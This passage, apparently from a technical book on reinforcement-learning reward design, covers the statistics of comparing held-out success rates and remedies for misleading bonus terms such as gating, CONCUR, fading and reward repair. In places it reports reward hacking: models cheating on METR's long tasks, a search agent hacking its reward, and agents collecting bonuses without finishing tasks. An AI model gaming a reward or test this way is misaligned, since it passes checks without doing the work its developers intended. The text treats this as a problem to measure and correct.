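The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both are based on the same model and the same attempts. This is partly because the test has few long tasks. METR (2026) estimates that 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the news site The Decoder reports that only five were designed to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

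METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model does the task as intended, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Researchers who report held-out success for a model that cheats should therefore state how they counted cheating and how many attempts this affected.

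## How many test runs are needed before a gap can be believed?

The security agent trained with a speed bonus finished at 75% held-out success, and the one trained without a bonus finished at 83%, each measured over 100 test runs. Testing either agent again on 100 other machines would probably change its score by a few points, so some or all of the gap might be due to luck.

### The error in one success rate

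The standard error is the typical size of such chance changes. For a success rate p measured over n independent runs, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a success rate of 83% over 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 75.6% to 90.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

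That interval is slightly too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes every run, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail. This happened with Claude Opus 4.7, which solved all 120 runs of the security project's final benchmark.

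The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed score. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 74.5% to 89.1% for 83 successes in 100 runs, from 65.7% to 82.5% for 75 successes in 100, and from 96.9% to 100% for 120 successes in 120. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this interval for single success rates, and standard statistics software includes it.

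### Comparing 83% with 75%

When two models are tested on separate runs, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is √(3.76² + 4.33²) = 5.7 points, so the gap of 8 points is 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much in about 16% of such comparisons.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −3 to +19 points. The data are consistent with the bonus having no effect and with it causing a loss of 19 points, so they don't show whether it is harmful.

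In the pair of models that both had a latency bonus, the model with the speed bonus also scored 8 points lower, or 1.5 standard errors. The average of the two drops has a standard error of 3.9 points, and luck in testing would produce an average that large about 4% of the time. If luck in testing is the only source of error, the two drops together are stronger evidence than either alone.

How many runs would have settled the matter with one pair? The answer depends on the power of the test, meaning the chance that it detects a gap that really exists. For a power of 80% and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs per model is

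n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The table applies this to drops from 83%.

| True drop | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 73 |
| 15 points | 125 |
| 8 points | about 400 |
| 5 points | about 980 |
| 2 points | about 5,800 |

With 100 runs per model, the power to detect an 8-point drop is only 29%.

### The best of ten checkpoints

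The score of the model with the speed bonus also fell during training, from 90% at step 400 to 75% at step 1,000. This 15-point fall is about 2.8 standard errors, but that figure probably overstates the evidence. The researchers tested ten checkpoints and picked step 400 because it scored well, and the best of ten scores is usually higher than that checkpoint's true average.

Suppose all ten checkpoints had a true success rate of 85% and each was scored over 100 runs. The scores would vary by chance, and the highest would average about 90%. Comparing that score with the last checkpoint's would show a fall of about 5 points on average, even though the true success rate never changed.

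This objection weakens the evidence for the 15-point fall but doesn't eliminate it. If success had stayed constant, a given earlier checkpoint would beat the last one by 15 points about 0.2% of the time. There were nine earlier checkpoints, so the chance that at least one would do so is at most 2%. The falls of 5 points without a bonus and 3 points with only the latency bonus are no larger than we would expect from selection alone. Selection doesn't affect the 8-point comparisons, because they use step 1,000 for every model, whatever its score.

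The solution is to run the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks and report only the new result. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* did this for its final model, using a benchmark that had played no part in selecting it. The model's score of 93.3% is a fair estimate for that benchmark, but it can't correct the earlier 90% because the machines were different.

Score selection has misled comparisons between methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined Atari agents trained on only two to three hours of play. Some studies reported an agent's final score, while others used rules that involved the maximum over training. Switching rules changed the scores by more than the real difference between methods. A method called CURL had seemed better than one called DER, but under CURL's scoring rule, DER scored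 far higher than CURL's published result.

### A ranking from 36 questions

Verma made both mistakes with his search agent, choosing checkpoints by their scores on about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 41.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks, but the best one stayed the same.

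If the score of 66.7% meant 24 correct answers out of 36, its Wilson interval runs from 50% to 80%. The later score of 55.6% is within that range, so the drop could be due to chance. On a 36-question test, each correct answer is worth almost 3 percentage points.

Even with 500 questions per dataset, the same version scored 30.8% overall in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, too large a difference to be due to chance. Verma suspects that the evaluations differed in something like the test files, the description of the search tool or the way the software extracted answers, but he doesn't say what the correct score is. A standard error measures only chance variation, so it doesn't account for changes in the test itself.

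### Failures that cluster

The formulas so far assume that every run is independent. The security project's held-out machines came from ten families of vulnerability, such as leaked passwords and badly configured scheduled tasks. If a model can't exploit one family, it will fail on most machines in that family, so ten failures there give little more information than one or two would. In the extreme case where a model either always or never solves the machines in a given family, 100 runs contain only as much information as ten, one from each family.

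The project's final benchmark shows how much grouping runs by scenario can change the standard error. The trained agent succeeded in 112 of 120 runs, ten on each of 12 scenarios. All eight failures were on one scenario, escaping from a Docker container, which belonged to a family the researchers had deliberately left out of training. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Miller's formula, which first adds up the deviations within each scenario, gives 6.4 points, nearly three times as much. Miller found a similar ratio in a reading test with several questions about each passage.

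The larger figure is the right one for predicting success on other kinds of vulnerability. Someone interested only in these 12 scenarios can treat them as fixed and use a smaller figure. Even the adjusted figure is rough with so few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it were also unreliable for small tests. Testing on more families would help more than further runs on the same ones.

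### Testing on the same tasks

Comparisons become more precise when both models face the same tasks, because neither can then get an easier set. Suppose two models solve 83 and 75 of the same 100 tasks. They both solve 71, only the first solves 12, only the second solves 4, and neither solves the remaining 13. The 84 tasks on which they agree don't affect the difference. Its standard error is

√(12 + 4 − 8²/100) / 100 = 0.039

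or 3.9 points, against 5.7 for separate tasks. About 190 tasks would then be enough to detect an 8-point gap, instead of 400.

That split is invented but realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that pairing typically halves the variance, which halves the number of tasks needed. For agents in simulated worlds, pairing means saving the seeds that generate the test levels. The security project generated each machine from a seed, so it could have tested all its models on identical machines.

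Repeating each task reduces the error further, because a model that samples its answers may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Extra attempts can't remove the error that comes from having only 198 questions.

A training curve doesn't show that error, because every checkpoint is usually tested on the same questions. Wang describes two training runs tested on 500 programming tasks, one of which was ahead at every step. When he treated the tests as separate, he found no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

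### More test runs or more training runs?

All these methods measure particular trained models, but a designer usually wants to know about the bonus. Training again with the same bonus and a different seed would produce a different model, because the seed determines random choices such as the order of the tasks and the actions the agent tries. If one seed happens to produce a poor model, 10,000 test runs of that model will measure its performance precisely but won't show whether the bonus is to blame.

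The next table assumes a success rate of around 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points from seeds alone. Verma reports about that much variation between his own repeated training runs, though his figure includes some error from testing.

| Models trained per reward | Test runs per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.1 points |
| 1 | 400 | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 7.1 points |
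| 4 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 16 | 25 | 3.3 points |

Testing four models 100 times each gives a much better comparison than testing one model 10,000 times. At Verma's level of variation, detecting an effect of 8 points takes about seven seeds per reward, 5 points takes 16, and 2 points takes 99. He applied this standard to his own results and withdrew a claim, based on one seed, that storing a model's weights in 4 bits did not reduce its quality.

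The security project compared its four rewards using one training run each. If its seeds varied as much as Verma's, the standard error of the average 8-point drop rises from 3.9 to 6.3 points, which puts the drop 1.3 standard errors from zero. The speed bonus may well have done harm, but this experiment isn't enough to show that it did.

The effect of the training seed varies between tests. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one set of questions, more pairs of models differed significantly than chance variation in testing would produce, and on another set fewer did.

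Agarwal and colleagues found that studies of game-playing agents usually reported 3 to 10 training runs, while researchers commonly believed that 20 or 30 were enough. They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and averaged each score over 100 test episodes, so chance in testing had little effect. Reliable estimates of the median score across games still took 50 to 100 runs. They recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which needs fewer runs. Their figures describe agents from around 2020, so we can't use them to determine how many runs a language model needs today.

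### One attempt or several?

Two bonuses can also swap places when the measure of success changes. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In this invented example, a tidiness bonus makes a model dependable on fewer tasks, while a novelty bonus makes it less dependable on more:

| | Tasks within reach | Success per attempt on those | One attempt | Eight attempts |
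|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness bonus | 60% | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| Novelty bonus | 80% | 60% | 48% | 80% |

The tidiness bonus is ahead by 6 points on one attempt but behind by 20 over eight attempts. Similarly, among the novelty bonuses for maths answers described earlier, the version with the best single-attempt score sometimes did worse than no bonus over 32 attempts.

Verma recommends single-attempt success for claims about reliability, since users normally get one answer, and pass@k for claims about what a model can do. Several attempts are useful in practice when a checker can pick out the one that worked. But if a question has few possible answers, allowing several attempts can inflate the score of a model that guesses.

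Making exactly k attempts at each task gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, m, count the successes, s, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 77%. The same 16 attempts also give the single-attempt rate, 12.5%.

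### Setting a limit before training

Suppose a designer wants to stop a run if held-out success falls by 8 points while the training reward keeps rising. The following plan assumes independent tasks and a success rate near 83%.

1. Choose the measure and write it down, including the number of attempts and the step limit. In one of Verma's comparisons, the winning method depended on whether he looked at validation accuracy at a fixed step or the highest training reward. Choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick the flattering measure.
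2. Test the starting model twice under the same conditions. The true difference is zero, so a large gap means that the test is noisier than the formulas suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.
3. Calculate how many runs the limit requires. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this, and that also corrects for making many comparisons.
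4. Test each checkpoint with 100 runs. Keep the best one so far as a reference, and give it 400 fresh runs to replace its flattering first score.
5. If a later checkpoint scores 8 points below the reference, investigate before stopping. Luck alone will cause this at about 3% of checks. A true fall of 15 points will trigger it about 92% of the time, and a true fall of 8 points about half the time.
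6. Run both checkpoints on the same 400 new tasks, and stop if the 95% interval for the loss lies entirely above zero. Even without any benefit from pairing, this will confirm a true 8-point loss about 80% of the time.

If the interval includes zero, training can continue, but the designer can't call the bonus harmless unless the whole interval lies below the smallest loss that would matter.

The plan compares two checkpoints from one training run, so it needs no extra seeds. To show that the bonus caused the drop in held-out success, the designer has to train several models with the bonus and several without it.

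## How can a bonus be redesigned once a gap is found?

If a model is found to earn most of its bonus on wrong answers, the designer can restrict the bonus to right ones. This would not help an agent that has memorised its training mazes, because that agent earns its bonus on mazes it solves. The table lists the main remedies and the problems they address.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
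|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Bonuses the agent can collect in a loop | Distribution shift |
| Clip and Delta | Process scores that reward padding | Errors in the scores themselves |
| Gating | Bonuses for failed attempts | A faulty success check, distribution shift |
| Reweighting within groups | Small bonuses that standardising inflates | Distribution shift |
| Fading out | A bonus that misleads late in training | Habits that later training doesn't undo |
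| Repair from diagnostics | Mistakes in the reward code | Tasks where no bonus helps |
| Tuning on validation tasks | Bonuses that favour memorising | Differences between validation tasks and real use |
| Stopping early | A decline after a peak | A bonus that lowers the peak |
| Dropping the bonus | All harm from the bonus | Sparse reward |

### Paying the bonus only for right answers

An agent earns a gated bonus only, or mainly, when it has solved the task. Verma adopted this design after his search agent's held-out accuracy fell while its training score rose. His new reward was

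R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · A

F1 measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. A is the weighted sum of the other four terms, the grounding bonus minus the three penalties. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor F1 · σ(F1) is the gate.

This table compares the gated reward with the plain sum F1 + A that Verma used before, for an answer with A = 0.5.

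| F1 | Gate | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

With the plain sum, a wrong answer with A = 0.5 earned as much as a half-right answer with A = 0, but with the gate it earns nothing. The gate also stops GRPO from training on the bonus alone when every answer in a group has an F1 of 0, since all the rewards are then equal.

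But if the model almost never produces a partly correct answer, the gate brings back the sparse reward the designer wanted to avoid. Verma recommends gating only once the model succeeds some of the time. Until then, he suggests training on worked examples or giving partial credit.

He also argues that the gate has to be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need this because it uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it. A smooth gate is useful in practice because it gives a partly correct answer part of the bonus. The σ matters little here, since it only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over the whole range of F1, and multiplying A by F1 alone would have a similar effect.

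### Penalties disappear too

The gate multiplies the penalties along with the bonus, so wasteful behaviour goes unpunished when the answer is wrong. An agent that answers wrongly after twenty pointless searches earns 0, the same as one that answers wrongly after a single search.

Large penalties can also make a perfect answer earn less than a half-right one, because they count most when the answer is right. If the penalties exceed the grounding bonus by 1.2 (A = −1.2), a perfect answer earns 1 − 0.73 × 1.2 = 0.12, while a half-right answer with the same A earns 0.13. The reward keeps rising all the way to F1 = 1 only if the penalties exceed the bonus by no more than about 1.08.

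For agents that fill in web forms, Verma proposes splitting the reward terms into three groups. Penalties for malformed actions, unsafe actions and loops always apply. Rewards for progress apply once a program has confirmed it, for example by checking that a form contains the correct values, not just that the agent clicked on it. Only rewards for efficiency and similar qualities depend on success.

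This restores the punishment for waste. But when every answer in a group fails, the penalties are again the only difference between the answers' rewards, and GRPO's standardising inflates them. The model may then learn to fail with fewer penalties rather than to succeed.

### Did the gate work?

Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In his comparison table, he describes a run without the gate as surviving but doing worse, and he gives no scores. The best version of the agent also used a separate technique to keep the model's answers varied, so its results don't measure the effect of the gate alone.

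He reports that the gated agent, which has four billion parameters, averaged 28.2% on six question-answering tests, against 33.9% for Search-R1, a published agent with three billion. The gated agent scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (61.1% against 58.7%) but much lower on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects (18.5% against 43.5%).

Even these figures may not describe the gated agent. Verma gives the same TriviaQA and Natural Questions scores for an experiment with the search tool's description that the book presents before the gate. His two larger evaluations of the best version are also inconsistent with each other. The formula removes the incentive to collect bonuses on wrong answers, but its effect on held-out success remains unmeasured.

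Gating depends on the success check, so a wrong answer that passes the check now earns the bonus too. Gating also does not fix distribution shift. The security agent earned its speed bonus only on successful attempts, yet it finished with lower held-out success than the agent without the bonus, although chance may explain some of that difference.

### Weighing several rewards

Even with a gate, a group in which every answer is correct can train the model on the bonus alone. *GDPO* has the same weakness. It standardises each reward term separately, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the whole batch.

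A trivially lower bonus can reduce a correct answer's score more than being wrong and getting no bonus does. In the example from *CONCUR* with eight correct answers, the one with a slightly lower bonus scored −2.47. If four answers are instead correct with a full bonus and four are wrong with none, each wrong answer scores only −1.87. Both scores are from before the final rescaling and weight success and the bonus equally.

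Verma standardised each of his five reward terms separately, in a method of his own that shares the initials GDPO. None of its four versions beat his gated reward. He says this is because the terms tend to rise and fall together, and because giving them all the same spread makes correctness count no more than other terms, such as avoiding repeated searches. A larger weight on correctness would counter the second problem. The four failures are also weaker evidence against the method because one version was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory at about step 213.

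*CONCUR* proposes changing the bonus scores after standardising them, using two rules within each group:

- An answer with a higher main reward can't have a lower bonus score.
- Answers with the maximum main reward all have the same bonus score.

The main reward might be the share of tests that a program passes. The method finds the scores closest to the original ones that satisfy both rules. It first averages the bonus scores of all the answers with the maximum main reward. Then, wherever a better answer still has a lower bonus score than a worse one, it averages those as well. In this invented example, four programs also earn a bonus for brevity:

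| Program | Tests passed | Brevity bonus | Standardised | After both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.4 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| B | 100% | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| C | 75% | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| D | 50% | 0.2 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

Program C no longer gains on A and B by being shorter. Program D keeps its low score because it is the longest and the least correct.

With a pass-or-fail check, every correct answer gets the maximum main reward, so the method removes all bonus differences among correct answers. A brevity bonus then can't favour a short correct answer over a long one, though that may be why the designer added it.

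An adaptive version, CONCUR-A, can restore those differences if the bonus tends to rank answers in the same order as the main reward. It takes pairs of reasonably good answers with different main rewards, and subtracts the share that the bonus ranks incorrectly from the share it ranks correctly. If the average result is more than two standard errors above zero, CONCUR-A stops applying the second rule to that bonus. A pass-or-fail check never provides such pairs, so the second rule always applies there.

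The researchers trained three models on a mixture of maths, coding, instruction following and writing. Every task had a length bonus, which shrank when an answer ran too long, and writing tasks had a second bonus from a reward model. The table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks. CONCUR-T is the version that always applies both rules.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR-T | CONCUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
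| Qwen3-4B | 54.7 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

Separate standardising made little difference by itself, while the two rules added more than four points. The trust measure also contributed little. The two versions finished within a point of each other on every model, and the researchers recommend the simpler one.

Removing the gated bonuses from GDPO training raised maths scores by more than seven points on every model but lowered writing scores by more than four. Both versions of the new method kept most of the maths gain and still beat GDPO on writing. Halving the weight of the bonuses raised maths scores much less than removing them did, because even a small bonus decides the ranking when every answer is correct.

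One drawback of the improvement is that correct maths answers earned less of the length bonus by the end of training than before it. The writing results also depend on the judge. When a second judge model scored the same texts, OLMo's writing under the new method ranked below five of the seven existing methods in the comparison. All the results come from one mixture of tasks, and all but one of its gated bonuses rewarded short answers.

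### Fading the bonus out

A bonus that helps an agent find the task reward early in training may only distract it later. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) proposes policy-invariant explicit shaping, which gradually removes the bonus and never adds it to the task reward.

The agent keeps two estimates for each action: Q, the future task reward it expects, and P, the future bonus it expects. It usually chooses the action with the highest value of

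Q + ξP

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 200, the bonus has half its original weight in episode 101 and none from episode 201 onwards.

The bonus never enters Q, so once ξ is 0, the agent's choices depend only on the task reward. From then on, it learns as it would without a bonus. Under standard conditions, including enough exploration, its policy is guaranteed to converge to the best one for any bonus, even a misleading one.

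Behboudian and colleagues tested their method with misleading advice in a grid of four squares, where the agent earned a bonus for moving away from the goal. The agent still learned the shortest route. With helpful advice, agents learned faster than they did without advice, both in a 20×20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

However, the researchers chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for the misleading bonus and 50 for the helpful one in the four-square grid. A designer who doesn't know whether a bonus is helpful can't choose C this way.

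The guarantee also covers only unlimited training. If the run has 1,000 episodes and the bonus disappears at episode 950, the agent has only 50 episodes to unlearn whatever it learned from the bonus. The fair test measures held-out success after a long period of training without the bonus.

Many projects use a cruder approach and lower β to zero during training. This gives less protection because the policy learns from a reward that includes the bonus, with no separate estimate of the task reward alone. If the model has settled on neat but wrong answers by the time β reaches zero, it may never produce a correct answer for the task reward to reinforce.

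When every answer in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels β, so the bonus keeps its full effect on that group until β reaches exactly zero. To fade the bonus gradually, the designer has to drop the division or apply β after standardising.

### Repairing the reward from diagnostics

Sometimes the bonus is simply badly written, like the payment for each forward step that had an agent walking in circles. Wang and colleagues automated the repair of such mistakes:

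1. A language model writes a reward function from a description of the task.
2. An agent trains with it for 500 episodes.
3. A program looks for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If the reward is below 0.1 and the success rate below 10%, the bonuses may be too weak.
4. The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version.

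After up to three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes with the final version. On the larger key-and-door task, average success over ten seeds was 97.6%, compared with 58.3% for reward functions the language model wrote in a single attempt. On KeyCorridor, another task with a locked door, average success was 86.7%, compared with 31.2%. These figures are again from training, not held-out tests.

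The warnings may account for little of the improvement. With only the numerical results as input to the language model, success was 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without warnings about the particular run, raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining differences from the full method could be due to chance.

A stricter comparison gave the language model the same full instructions for its single attempt as for the repairs. Across three language models and two tasks, no difference between the single attempt and the repairs remained significant after a correction for six comparisons. Writing several reward functions and keeping the best was also competitive. A designer may therefore get most of the benefit from a checklist of known errors.

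The first warning can also raise false alarms. An agent that regularly finds the key and opens the door is making progress, but it might earn 0.6 in milestone bonuses while still rarely reaching the goal, which would trigger the warning. In a small test on KeyCorridor with three runs per version, switching that warning off raised success from 71% to 100%.

### Tuning the bonus on validation tasks

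To deal with distribution shift, which none of these repairs targets, the designer has to judge a bonus by how agents trained with it perform outside the training tasks. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with an automatic search called Generalization via Evolutionary Reward Shaping.

In the outer loop of the search, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES proposes settings for the bonus. In the inner loop, an agent trains with that bonus in the training environments. Each setting's score is the return its agent earns in separate validation environments, excluding the bonus. CMA-ES then proposes new settings close to those that scored well.

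In the maze example, a speed bonus that favoured memorised routes would score badly, because those routes work in only 20% of new mazes. The search would move towards a smaller speed bonus, or towards a bonus for looking around if the designer had included one as an option.

Searching for bonus settings by validation score in effect turns the validation tasks into training tasks for the bonus, even though no agent trains on them, so they no longer work as a held-out test. Suppose the search tries 50 settings that all lead to a true success rate of 80%, and tests each on 100 validation tasks. The best score would be about 89% by chance alone. Some settings may also suit peculiarities of those tasks, and the search will tend to select them.

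Only the third set of tasks, kept for the final result, can then measure held-out success. If the validation tasks share a shortcut with the training tasks, such as a door that is always in the north wall, the search won't reveal it. The search also takes a lot of compute, since each of the 50 settings requires its own training run.

### Stopping earlier or dropping the bonus

When held-out success rises and then falls, the easiest fix is to keep the checkpoint from before the fall. The choice of checkpoint should depend on held-out success. In Verma's runs, the reward lagged behind the model's ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten steps of flat reward are not enough reason to stop training.

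Changes in behaviour may give an earlier warning. In his failed experiments with separate standardising, the number of search turns per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. He suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when that number exceeds 1.5 times its normal level, though he tuned this threshold only to his own runs.

Early stopping can't recover success that the bonus prevented the model from reaching. In the invented run with the layout bonus, success peaked at about 28% before templates took over. Repeating the calculation with β = 0 gives:

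| Round | Success with the bonus | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 12 | 28% | 27% |
| 20 | 28% | 30% |
| 100 | 9% | 30% |

The bonus is worth using if the budget is five rounds. With 20 rounds or more, the model does better without it, even if you stop the run with the bonus at its best point.

Dropping the bonus is realistic only if the agent sometimes succeeds without one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents with no bonus solved 27.2% of episodes in FourRooms, a navigation task, compared with 23.3% for agents trained with the repaired reward functions and 17.7% for those trained with hand-made bonuses. On the larger key-and-door task, agents rarely succeeded without a bonus, so dropping it would leave them almost nothing to learn from.
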